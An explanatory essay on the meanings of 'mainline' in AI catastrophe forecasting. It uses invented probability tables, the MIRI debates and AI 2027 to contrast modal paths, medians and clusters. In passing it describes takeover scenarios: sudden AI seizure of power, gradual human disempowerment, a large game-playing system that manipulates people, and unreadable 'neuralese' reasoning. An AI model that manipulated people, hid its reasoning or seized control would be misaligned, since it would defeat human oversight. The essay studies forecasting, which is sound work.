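# What "mainline" means in AI catastrophe forecasting: most probable path, median world or cluster of similar paths

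## What three things can a "mainline" be?

In AI catastrophe forecasting, a mainline is the course of events that a forecaster treats as their main expectation. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent human loss of control to AI systems. Forecasters usually consider several ways advanced AI could turn out, some good and some terrible, and give each a rough probability. When asked what they expect, they may describe one of these and call it their mainline.

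A forecaster's "mainline" can mean at least three things. It may be the single most probable path of those the forecaster considered. It may be the median world when possible futures are ordered by, say, the year in which some AI milestone arrives. Or it may be a cluster of similar paths that together carry a large share of the probability. The same beliefs can produce a different mainline under each reading, as a small table of invented numbers can show.

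### Paths, branch points and clusters

A complete forecast is a probability distribution, which is a list of possible futures with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. Tilmann Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts ought to take this form, and notes that people still ask for single values because of decisions they have to make, reporting requirements or tradition. Like a single value, a mainline summarizes the distribution and leaves most of it out, but it is usually a story rather than a number.

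Futures unfold step by step, so they can be drawn as a tree. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020), by Genewein, McGrath and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defines such trees formally. Each node is a possible state of affairs, and each arrow leaving it carries the probability of moving to the next state. The probabilities on the arrows leaving a node add up to 100%. The tree starts at a root, which for a forecaster is the present day, and ends in leaves, which are the last states the forecaster chooses to describe.

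A path runs from root to leaf and represents a complete sequence of events from now to an outcome. An outcome is the end state, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, whatever path led there. A branch point is any node where events can go more than one way. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has a branch point where the story splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending.

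The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a gradual loss of human control and, if that happens, a 35% chance that it happens through economic competition. The path "gradual loss of control through economic competition" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%.

Interesting questions are often about many paths at once, such as "Does AI cause a catastrophe?", since many different paths lead to one. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the full paths in which it occurs (Herlau, 2022, *Active learning of causal probability trees*). A cluster is a set of paths that someone groups together because they share stated features, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those paths.

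Adding probabilities works only if no future is counted twice. A forecaster who gives 30% to "sudden takeover" and 40% to "catastrophe before 2035" can't add the two to get 70%, because a sudden takeover in 2031 would belong to both. The forecaster needs a partition, a division of all possible futures into categories that don't overlap and leave nothing out, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

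Paths also have to be similarly detailed to be compared. Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, so "AI systems take over" will always be at least as probable as "AI systems take over in the spring of 2031 after a cyberattack". Ranking the vague one higher for that reason would be meaningless. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year future history, was careful to claim only that he knew of no other trajectory that was "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible" to him.

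In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable item. The median is the point at which the probabilities, added up in order from one end, reach 50%. Finding the median therefore requires something to order the possibilities by, such as a date, while finding the mode requires only a list of items with their probabilities.

### Six invented paths

The table below gives one imaginary forecaster's beliefs, using invented numbers. "Transformative AI" means, roughly, AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The year beside each path is when transformative AI arrives, which may not be the year of the catastrophe. The last column adds up the probabilities from the earliest year onward.

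| Path | What happens | Outcome | Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI systems suddenly seize power | Catastrophe | 2029 | 22% | 22% |
| B | Humans gradually lose control through economic competition | Catastrophe | 2033 | 14% | 36% |
| C | Humans gradually lose control through military delegation | Catastrophe | 2034 | 13% | 49% |
| D | Humans gradually lose control through political dependence | Catastrophe | 2035 | 13% | 62% |
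| E | Safety work succeeds | No catastrophe | 2037 | 20% | 82% |
| F | States slow AI development | No catastrophe | 2045 | 18% | 100% |

Both kinds of catastrophe come from the literature. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička contrasts conventional accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which human influence gradually erodes. Path A belongs with the conventional accounts.

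Paths B and D borrow from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known gradual account. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers' spending power falls with them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. No AI system has to plot against anyone for this to happen, and it could still end with humanity unable to command resources or influence events. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture as the third domain, alongside the economy and the state; the table uses the military instead, to have a third clearly different route.

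In practice these routes would overlap, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one domain spills over into the others. To keep the six rows separate, the labels on B, C and D name the domain in which people first lose control permanently. Each row stands for every future that fits its description, so the table covers all possible futures. Six rows are far too few to show how the future could actually branch. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios show societies sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition, and he expects the real future to fork more often than those scenarios do. But six rows are enough to distinguish the three meanings of "mainline".

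First, a mainline can be the most probable path, or modal path. Here that is A, the sudden seizure of power, which has the highest probability of any row at 22%. It is only two percentage points ahead of E, the path in which safety work succeeds. A path can be the most probable of those listed without being more likely than not, so a forecaster who names A as the mainline also believes there is a 78% chance that something else will happen.

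Ranking the futures by the arrival year of transformative AI gives a different answer. The cumulative probability is 49% by the end of 2034 and 62% by the end of 2035, so the median year is 2035. The path with that date is D, in which people lose control through political dependence. A forecaster who describes "the median world" from this table will therefore describe D, even though D has a probability of only 13%, tied with C for the lowest in the table. D's place in the middle depends almost entirely on the total probabilities of the earlier and later paths.

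The distinction between mode and median is standard for forecasts of dates alone. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project defines the modal year as the one it thinks most likely for a given milestone, and the median arrival date as the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. The project complains in the same post that several newspapers confused the two by comparing its old modal prediction with its new medians. In the invented table, the modal year is 2029 and the median year is 2035, so a reporter who made the same mistake could conclude that a forecast had moved by six years when it had not changed.

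The modal year can also differ from the year of the modal path. They match in this table because each path has a different date. If B, C and D were all dated 2034, the modal year would be 2034, at 40%, but the modal path would still be A, in 2029.

Now group the rows by the kind of story they tell. B, C and D are all gradual losses of control, and together they come to 14 + 13 + 13, or 40%. The remaining groups have one path each: sudden seizure at 22%, successful safety work at 20%, a slowdown by states at 18%. Read this way, the mainline is gradual loss of control, with transformative AI arriving between 2033 and 2035. It has nearly twice the probability of the modal path, although none of its three members gets above 14% alone. (A different grouping of the same rows could give a different winner.)

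Four of the six paths, A to D, end in catastrophe, and their probabilities add up to 62%. This forecaster therefore thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, even though the most likely path to it, A, has a 78% chance of not happening. Even if a catastrophe occurs, it probably won't follow path A. Removing the paths without a catastrophe and rescaling the rest, which Genewein and colleagues call conditioning, gives A 22 parts out of 62, or about 35%. Gradual loss of control has the other 65%.

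### How two people with one table can seem to disagree

Suppose two forecasters, Vera and Omar, agree on every number in the table, and someone asks each of them for a mainline. Vera takes the word to mean the most probable path, and answers that AI systems will suddenly seize power, with transformative AI arriving in 2029. Omar takes it to mean the group of similar paths with the highest total probability, and answers that humans will slowly lose control, with transformative AI arriving in the mid-2030s.

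Anyone in the audience would conclude that Vera and Omar disagree about nearly everything important. Vera seems to expect the technology at least four years earlier than Omar does, and she seems to fear a coup by machines, while he fears a long decline. The difference would even appear to affect what people should work on now, since Kulveit and colleagues hold that the gradual danger calls for substantially different research and policy. A third colleague with the same table, who thinks of a mainline as the median world, would say "political dependence, 2035" and seem preoccupied with an unusual specialist concern.

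The mistake would become clear if Vera and Omar were offered bets. Both would value a ticket that pays $100 if path A comes true at $22, a similar ticket on gradual loss of control at $40, and one on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2034 at $49. Neither would want to bet against the other on anything in the table, because they have the same opinion about the future and have only summarised it differently.

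Forecasters who disagree can also state the same mainline. A fourth forecaster who gave path A a probability of 90% would state the same mainline as Vera, and the audience would think the two agreed.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used a survey in which forecasters of American growth and inflation gave both a single prediction and a set of probabilities. Most of the single predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The others tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. In a passage that Gneiting quotes, they suggest that confusion probably arises when a survey asks for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters may report a mean, others a median and others a mode.

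Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. A statistician and a pessimist each predict the daily value of a highly volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the exact process that generates the values and always reports the true mean, while the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has a much lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which for this asset is less than half the mean. If the statistician had reported medians instead, her average absolute error would have been 0.86.

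Opinion surveys about AI have the same feature, except that the spread is across people rather than futures. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers. A writer could honestly report either figure as "what AI researchers think". Before the Harvard event in the paper's title, the audience answered an adapted version of the question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, so the choice would hardly have mattered there.

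The Federal Reserve's economic projections use both the mode and the median. Four times a year, participants in the committee that sets American interest rates submit projections for growth, unemployment and inflation. The Federal Reserve's explainer *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?* describes these as the values each participant views as most likely, which makes them modes. The published summary gives the median across participants, of whom there were 18 in June 2026 according to The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). The headline figure is therefore a median of modes, and it need not be the median of any participant's own distribution.

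## How have forecasters used the word, and do they need a mainline at all?

Much of the argument over the word "mainline" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. In September 2021 he held an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. An anonymous guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate their work. Yudkowsky answered, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, that he didn't know and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could still prepare for an unknown miracle, and that this probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline".

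Yudkowsky uses "miracle" for something that violates his model of the world in a helpful way, and "mainline" for what happens if the model is right. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow about a year later. After two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies of the code from each other. He didn't commit to the details. In one version, French intelligence steals the code and passes it to three companies. In another, the builders fear an arms race and push ahead too early, and everybody dies in both versions. Of the three readings, this is closest to the cluster, because it includes many paths that differ in their events but share a cause and an ending.

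Readers who replied to the transcript used the word in a similar way. One suggested that someone this pessimistic should work on less likely futures with better odds, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. In that example, the main line had a 75% probability and included any future in which something like existing machine learning reached a decisive level of capability first, which covers an enormous number of paths. Another reader restated the suggestion as raising the chance of success in "non-mainline scenarios".

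### Yudkowsky's case for concrete stories

Two months later, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* recorded a debate about why optimists and pessimists disagree so much. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky argued that optimism about AGI survives because optimists describe the future abstractly. He thought that once they sketch a specific plan or event, it becomes much more obvious that it won't work.

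His example was an AGI that "just helps humans". Asked how powerful it is, the optimist pictures it providing instructions for building molecular machines and says it is powerful enough to save the world. Asked how safe it is, the optimist pictures it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof and says it is very safe. Each answer may be right about the system the optimist is picturing, but they are about different systems. An optimist who had to write down one system and stick to it would notice the problem.

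Shah didn't think this described him, and he had the same complaint about stories of doom. He didn't object to the part where a hostile superintelligence designs a pathogen, but he saw much less detail about how people came to build it and why its goals differed enough from theirs to cause extinction. The simple concrete stories seemed wrong to him and the complicated ones didn't sound plausible, whether they ended well or badly.

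He offered concrete examples anyway. An AI assistant could inspect another neural network and label its internal parts in terms people understand, or rewrite the whole network as readable program code. It could also search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly, which researchers could then use for training or testing. Yudkowsky replied that he had thought of similar things, but that better transparency would only give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, not a way to change the plan. Shah accepted that it was useful to spell out which kind of help they meant, but he thought doing so also showed that this wasn't the real disagreement. They differed over how hard it is to make AI systems want the right things, and the examples did little to narrow that difference.

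Shah then asked for a concrete story of doom. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games. In his story, its developers train it on video games, text, images, puzzles and robot tasks. While they are still debating whether to let it trade stocks, it works out that some of its problems involve people and starts trying to manipulate them. Yudkowsky then offered Shah a choice between a scenario in which humanity dies "with an unrealistic amount of dignity" and a realistic one in which it dies much faster, and went on to assume the first.

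A few minutes later he used the word itself. "On my mainline, where this is all happening at Deepmind," he wrote, he expected that at least one person in the company had read his work. He also supposed, for the sake of discussion, that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, understood the danger. The story therefore combined something he expected (DeepMind), something he was only granting (Hassabis's understanding) and a standard of conduct he had already called unrealistic, so it would be a mistake to read the whole story as his most probable path.

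Yudkowsky had objected to similar misreadings that same day. Shah had drafted a summary of an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo, and had referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument". In emails with Shah, Yudkowsky asked people not to call anything "main" unless he had done so himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. In a note attached to the Ngo debate, he extended the request to scenarios. He wanted people to write that he had sketched a hypothetical in a September 2021 conversation, instead of "Eliezer's main scenario for this is". The wording he preferred reports what he said without guessing what he believes, and he said that such guesses were often incorrect.

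### The 2022 argument over what a mainline is

MIRI published these debates as a series, and in March 2022 participants and readers discussed it as a whole in a comment thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, started the part of the discussion about the word "mainline". He thought Yudkowsky was trying to explain everything with one coherent picture of the world, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd" rather than "on their mainline". For instance, he had the impression that Yudkowsky had been saying what he actually expected of politics, while Ngo had answered with optimistic possibilities to balance the pessimism.

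Vaniver wasn't sure what explained the difference. Other people might have equally complete pictures but be worse at describing them, or they might think differently. Yudkowsky might also have narrow models like everyone else and just be more confident that they applied broadly. Ngo pointed out in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that other people seem to have less complete pictures to anyone who knows more about a subject than they do or is overconfident about it. The impression therefore couldn't show whether Yudkowsky knew more or was overconfident.

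Shah rejected the contrast between the two kinds of statement. When he says something might happen, he means he gives it a non-trivial probability, and an event he puts at 5% is as much a part of his beliefs as one he puts at 95%. As far as he could tell, a mainline was supposed to be a confident view of one particular future that answers many different but correlated questions, with each answer above 50% probability. This seemed to him such an obviously bad way to reason that he thought he had probably misunderstood it.

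The imaginary forecaster with the six paths does have a mainline in Shah's sense, but it contains only an outcome and a rough deadline, with no story connecting them. Catastrophe and transformative AI by the end of 2035 each get 62%, and the same four paths include both. Gradual loss of control gets 40% and sudden seizure gets 22%, so no answer to how humans lose control passes 50%.

Shah mainly objected that an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in. Talking only about the mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and throwing away the rest. He was happy to have a mainline on whether a pavement gets wet when it rains, but he saw no reason to expect one about something as complicated as the future. He anticipated the reply that no human brain can add up probabilities across countless possible worlds. He agreed that he could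 only approximate this, which he did by imagining some specific worlds in detail, looking at which important events tended to go together, and checking his probabilities for mistakes. He couldn't see why dropping all but one world would be a better approximation.

Vaniver's own definition was less demanding. He sometimes tracks a few fully worked-out hypotheses, usually two to five, reweighting them as he learns more. He calls each one a particle, after particle filtering, a statistical method that tracks an uncertain quantity with a set of weighted guesses. His mainline is the particle with the most weight, even if that is less than half. With five particles, the heaviest could have little more than 20%.

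Normally, though, his particles are incomplete models of the world, not full paths. Vaniver fixes the variables he can say something definite about and leaves the others open, because fixing everything would give him far too many particles to track. A particle with open details covers every path that fits it, so this kind of mainline is the most probable cluster on his list, and which cluster that is depends on what he left open. In the six-path table, gradual loss of control is the heaviest particle until the forecaster specifies how it happens, which makes sudden seizure the heaviest.

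Vaniver also suggested that Yudkowsky might have meant something different, more like a startup's plan. Founders benefit from a plan in which everything works, even if they think events will almost certainly not go exactly that way. They can still consider it far more likely than any other equally detailed plan, which makes it the modal path. Kokotajlo made a more cautious version of this claim about his 2021 scenario. Vaniver had picked up the word from the debates and didn't claim to know which meaning was Yudkowsky's. He said he would be interested to hear Yudkowsky describe it.

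Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky in the series, didn't think "mainline" was a good way to describe a distribution over futures, except in unusual cases, though he too said he might not understand the word. He thought that stories in which everything fits neatly usually fail, unless they are written with hindsight, and often even then. His own method is closer to drawing random samples. He imagines several futures, and if he notices an inconsistency, he takes it into account and imagines new ones.

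Christiano also had a guess, which he called speculation, about why stating mainlines hadn't helped. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all plausible futures. When someone describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky notices the feature that breaks a regularity and calls the future improbable for that reason. The person who described it sees one scenario among many, unlikely only in the way that every detailed scenario is. Asking both of them for a mainline doesn't settle the disagreement, because each one's mainline is a distribution over worlds that are all individually improbable. Christiano's guess fits the September chat, in which Yudkowsky could swap one story for another while still claiming that nobody would make AGI safe in time.

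### One example as a test of consistency

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Shah was answering the wrong criticism, since nobody doubted that people could keep several scenarios in mind. Soares wrote in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that the trouble comes when people think about features instead of whole scenarios and lose track of which features are compatible. He gave the example of a person who claims to be picturing a number that is both even and odd. Showing that 14 is even and that 7 is odd doesn't help, because the person needs to produce one number that is both. Soares thought that almost nobody visibly tried to describe a hopeful future with AGI whose features were all compatible.

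John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, described the technique more generally. Someone building a model writes down conditions they expect a system to satisfy. Before proving anything from them, they look for one example that meets all the conditions. Finding one shows that the conditions don't contradict each other. It also shows what the conditions determine and what they leave open.

For an uncertain future, the conditions become things that tend to happen. The forecaster looks for one course of events in which most of them happen, then checks whether any of its details look unrealistic. Wentworth expected this check to reveal most problems. He saw this as the purpose of a mainline, and said explicitly that the mainline needn't have a high overall probability.

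An example can show that two features can occur together, but not that they often do. Two developments might each have a 50% chance and still coincide in only 1% of futures, and a good writer could describe one of those futures vividly. So the test is better for finding impossible combinations than for estimating how likely the possible ones are.

Soares also tried the test on his opponents, asking Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story in which things go well, "full of implausibly concrete details" but belonging to a fairly large cluster of outcomes that they found plausible. This is a careful way to ask for a narrated path, because the details only illustrate the cluster being forecast. Shah offered a rough document he had written a couple of years earlier. A commenter objected that its story still seemed to need a miracle, in which somebody works out how to align AI just in time. Shah agreed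 that the document didn't address this, and said he thought the real disagreement was about how intelligence works, which the document barely discussed.

### Does thinking in features make people too hopeful?

If people combine features carelessly, as Soares said, the mistake might always favour optimism. Yudkowsky had claimed in the debates that any consistent story about how things work gives a less hopeful forecast than freely combining the features one would like. Shah accepted the point in the abstract but thought it was weak, because someone who freely combined the most optimistic features would get a probability of doom near zero, and Shah's own estimate was well above that.

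He and Vaniver tested the claim on numbers in an exchange included in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so treating these features as independent implies that 50% × 50%, or 25%, of numbers are both. The true figure is zero. Shah replied with "even" and "divisible by 4". Here the same method gives 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, but every number divisible by 4 is even, so the true figure is 25%. Multiplying gives too high an answer when features exclude each other and too low an answer when one makes the other more likely.

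Each of them also gave an example from technology. Vaniver cited an analysis of plans for cultured meat. Bigger bioreactors look better on some criteria and smaller ones on others, but the projections seemed to depend on great progress on all the criteria at once, which would require bioreactors to be both much bigger and much smaller. Shah chose OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota. People had listed the abilities it would need, such as long-term planning and coordination with teammates, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all, but a fairly plain training method turned out to be enough.

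Vaniver answered that he was interested in what happens when people search for a solution, since they may settle on one whose features can't coexist. Shah agreed that search can produce a systematic error. Suppose someone thinks of ten schemes for making AI safe, each with a 10% chance of working, and all ten depend on the same fact about the world. Treating the schemes as independent gives a 65% chance that at least one works, but the real chance is still 10%. Shah said he didn't reason this way. Whether people in general are too hopeful about AI therefore depends on whether the features of a good outcome tend to support or exclude each other, and the examples of meat factories and Dota can't show which is true.

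### What they agreed on

Shah and Wentworth ended up largely in agreement. Shah called the consistency test very useful, and accepted that a forecaster whose distribution happens to contain a mainline gets similar benefits from it. But he wouldn't have called the test "mainline prediction", since Vaniver seemed to allow each person only one mainline at a time. Wentworth explained that keeping track of a mainline was only one way to do the test. His argument doesn't require the example used to be the forecaster's most probable path. In the debates, Shah had used a version of an AI oversight method that he considered stupidly inefficient and didn't expect anyone to adopt, but it could still show that the technical properties he wanted were compatible.

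Shah also accepted that, on Vaniver's definition, he had been talking about his mainline at some points in the debates. At other points, when he described whole worlds, he meant one of his ten most likely worlds. Vaniver argued that it was worth having a mainline about AI, but didn't defend the view that people should always have one.

Another commenter in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thought that a person who feels evenly split between two futures could keep two mainlines and spend time on both. The commenter also thought that telling a mainline story might be a mistake in some cases. Someone who is learning quickly may change their mind from day to day, so a description of their current view would be of little use. Someone else may see ten very different futures, each with a probability of about 10%. To name a mainline, that person would first have to decide which similarities between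 the futures matter, and the commenter expected many of those choices to feel arbitrary.

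## Why is the single most probable path usually improbable and untypical?

A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its events, each given the events before it. Every uncertain event a forecaster adds therefore makes the path less probable, even if the forecaster expects that event to happen. As a result, even the most probable path can be very unlikely if it is described in detail.

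For a path with n steps, the product rule is:

P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is the probability of a step once all the earlier steps have happened, which can be very different from its probability as seen today. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a serious AI accident. She thinks an international treaty restricting AI has a 60% chance after an accident and a 7.5% chance without one, so its overall chance is 18%. The path from accident to treaty then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. Multiplying 20% by the treaty's overall 18% would wrongly give 3.6%.

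Links of this kind slow the decline in a path's probability but can't reverse it. If every step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the path's probability is 51% after three steps and 41% after four. At 90% a step, it drops below half at the seventh step, and at 95%, at the fourteenth.

### Twenty branch points

If a story has 20 independent branch points and the expected event at each has an 80% chance, the most probable path is the one on which all 20 expected events happen. Its probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

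The next most probable paths are those on which exactly one expectation fails, and each has a probability of about 0.3%. The forecaster could truthfully claim that the story is four times as probable as any other equally detailed story and still be almost 99% sure that it won't happen as told.

The modal path is also odd because nothing unexpected happens on it. With a 20% chance of a departure at each of 20 points, the average path has four departures. Each departure replaces a factor of 0.8 with 0.2, making the path four times less probable. Any one path with exactly four departures is therefore 4⁴, or 256, times less probable than the modal path. But there are 4,845 such paths, one for each way to choose four of the 20 points, and their combined probability is about 22%.

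| Departures from expectation | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Probability of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.29% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 190 | 0.072% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.018% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.0045% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.0011% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 38,760 | 0.0003% | 10.9% |
| 7 or more | 988,116 | below 0.0001% | 8.7% |

Further down the table there are more paths, but each one is less probable. The combined probability of the paths with a given number of departures rises until that number reaches four, then falls. Paths with two to six departures together account for 84% of the probability.

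The modal path can still be a good guide to individual events. On average, 16 of its 20 events will happen, and no other path has a higher average. But it is a poor guide to the number of surprises, because it contains none and the chance of having no surprises is 1.2%.

### The typical set

Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, calls the paths that together carry most of the probability the typical set. It measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and rarer events carry more. In the 20-step story, an expected event carries 0.32 bits and a departure carries 2.32. The probability-weighted average, called the entropy, H, is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits per step.

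The typical set contains every path whose own average surprise per step is close to the entropy. Under the definition in the University of Victoria's *ECE 515 Information Theory*, a set of lecture notes, a sequence x of N symbols with probability p(x) is typical if

| −(1/N) log p(x) − H | < δ

where δ is a margin that the user chooses. A path with four departures averages exactly 0.72 bits per step, so it belongs to the typical set however small the margin is. The modal path averages only 0.32 bits. With a margin of 0.25, the typical set consists of the paths with two to six departures and leaves the modal path out. Those paths make up less than 6% of the roughly one million possible ones, yet the future has an 84% chance of being among them.

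The general lesson in the University of Victoria notes is that some outcomes may be more probable than any in the typical set, but the set has so many members that the actual result will almost certainly be one of them. The notes quote the textbook authors Cover and Thomas: "Almost all events are almost equally surprising".

The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *The Method of Types* quotes his remark that for most purposes one can treat long sequences as if there were only 2 to the power of H × N of them, all equally probable. For the 20-step story, that means about 22,000 paths, each with a probability of about one in 22,000. Twenty steps is rather short for this approximation, which improves with length. With 100 branch points of the same kind, a margin of 0.25 covers the paths with 8 to 32 departures, which together have more than 99% of the probability.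 The modal path then has a probability of about one in five billion.

The same thing happens when departures are rarer. David MacKay's 2003 textbook uses strings of 100 symbols, each with a 10% chance of being a 1 and otherwise a 0. Such a string typically contains about ten 1s, give or take three. The most probable string has no 1s, and its probability is about one in 38,000.

A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, a 2025 post that compared the scenario's early predictions with events, gave the more visual example of a random image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most probable image is completely black, but nearly all the images this process produces are about 49% white and look like grey static. At 100 by 100 pixels, the all-black image is about 10⁸⁵ times as probable as any particular image with 49% white pixels, yet it is still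 so improbable that nobody would ever see it.

The commenter suggested a remedy from physics. Physicists study a gas's pressure or temperature, which a vast number of particle arrangements share, rather than its single most probable arrangement. A forecaster can likewise choose a quantity that matters, such as the number of research breakthroughs by a certain date, and estimate its most probable value. In the 20-step story, the most probable number of departures is four. This is far more useful than the modal path's zero, although it doesn't show which expectations will fail.

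### Why picking the likeliest next event can miss the most probable path

In the 20-step story, a forecaster could find the most probable path by choosing the most likely event at every branch point, because no event affected the probabilities of later ones. If earlier events do affect later ones, this method gives a stepwise path, which may be far from the most probable path.

Suppose we are forecasting who will build the first superhuman AI system, again with invented numbers. There is a 60% chance that companies race each other and a 40% chance that a government merges their work into a national project. In a race, five evenly matched companies each have a 20% chance of winning, so each of those paths has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%. A national project would have a 90% chance of building the system first, so that path has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%.

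Someone who chooses the most likely event at each step picks the race first, because it has more total probability than the national project. That probability is split evenly among five companies, so whichever company they pick next, the path has a probability of 12%. The national project is three times as probable, which makes it the modal path.

To avoid this, the forecaster has to look ahead. One method is to work backwards from the ends of the tree and note the probability of the best continuation from each branch. Here it is 20% after a race and 90% after a merger. Multiplying these by the 60% chance of a race and the 40% chance of a merger gives 12% and 36%, so the modal path goes through the merger. This is easy with two steps, but nobody can do it in their head with 20 steps that all influence each other, which is why people who try to describe "the most likely future" usually give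 a stepwise path.

The same problem arises in the table of six invented paths. A forecaster who first picks the most likely kind of future, gradual loss of control, and then the most likely way for it to happen ends up with path B, at 14%, instead of the modal path, A, at 22%. The path chosen step by step therefore depends on how the questions are ordered and grouped, even when the probabilities of the complete paths stay the same.

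Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a real example in the 2025 comments. If someone lists an AI system's possible goals in fine detail, he wrote, the single most probable entry is that the system is very well aligned, meaning that it wants what its developers intended. But he and his colleagues thought misalignment as a whole was more likely in their scenario, so they chose misalignment first and then one of the most likely misaligned goals. In their story, AI systems come to value for their own sake the things that are useful for almost any purpose. In AXRP's *50*, an August 2026 podcast episode about the scenario, Lifland recalled that they had given this goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing directly from the detailed list would have produced an AI with good intentions and presumably a very different ending.

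### Surprises that never come

Lifland also told AXRP that a story will be too normal if its writer always chooses the most likely event. In his example, there is a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. The most likely outcome in any given month is then that nothing strange happens, so someone who writes the story month by month will leave the strange event out every time.

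If each month has an independent 3% chance of a surprise, a history with no surprises over 36 months has a probability of 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. It is by far the most probable single history, because a history with one surprise in a specified month has a probability of only about 1%. But there are 36 such histories, with a combined probability of 37%, so exactly one surprise is more likely than none. The chance of at least one is 67%. If there were five independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% chance a month, the history without any would have a probability of only 0.4%.

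Max Harms raised this problem in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, shortly after the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and gave examples of what might interrupt it, including a major terrorist attack, a superpower starting a war with its neighbour, and the discovery that an important chief executive was a criminal. He recognised that adding a few such events would make the story's general level of strangeness more realistic, but that each particular event would probably not happen.

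Harms described the project's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and he called the result the modal narrative, more likely than any other particular story. But choosing the most plausible step each time doesn't necessarily produce the most probable story overall. Lifland also described the method slightly differently.

According to Lifland's 2025 comments, the writers mostly chose what felt most likely at each point, but they also wanted the whole trajectory to feel plausible. He thought that choosing the mode every time would produce something unlike what they actually expected. For example, if they had chosen breakthroughs in AI design month by month, they might never have included any, because no specific breakthrough is likely in a specific month. They thought some would probably arrive before AI systems could do all the work of the best programmers, so they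 picked the ones that seemed most likely. One of these was "neuralese", in which an AI system reasons in long lists of numbers that people can't read, rather than in words.

This is a sensible remedy, but it leaves the story open to criticism. Harms considered neuralese highly uncertain because developers would need an algorithmic breakthrough to train it efficiently. Lifland had similarly said that any one of these improvements might have less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon. In the 2026 interview he acknowledged that including strange events gives critics more to attack, since the exact event in the story is probably very unlikely. He still thought the story perhaps included too few of them.

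Adding a few surprises on purpose also makes it harder to say what the story is. It is no longer the modal path or the stepwise path, and it isn't a random sample of the kind Paul Christiano said he imagines, because the writers chose likely surprises. Lifland accepted this in his comments, writing that the mode wasn't well defined for most decisions in the scenario. Readers can still ask whether the story contains roughly the right number of surprises.

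Forecasters have long known about this conflict. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) tried to describe the world 33 years ahead. They began by extending long-running trends into a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as one that seemed "less surprising than any other specific possibility". They also wrote that it would be very surprising if any 33-year period passed without many political and technological surprises. These statements are consistent because the first is about a single path and the second is about all the remaining paths combined.

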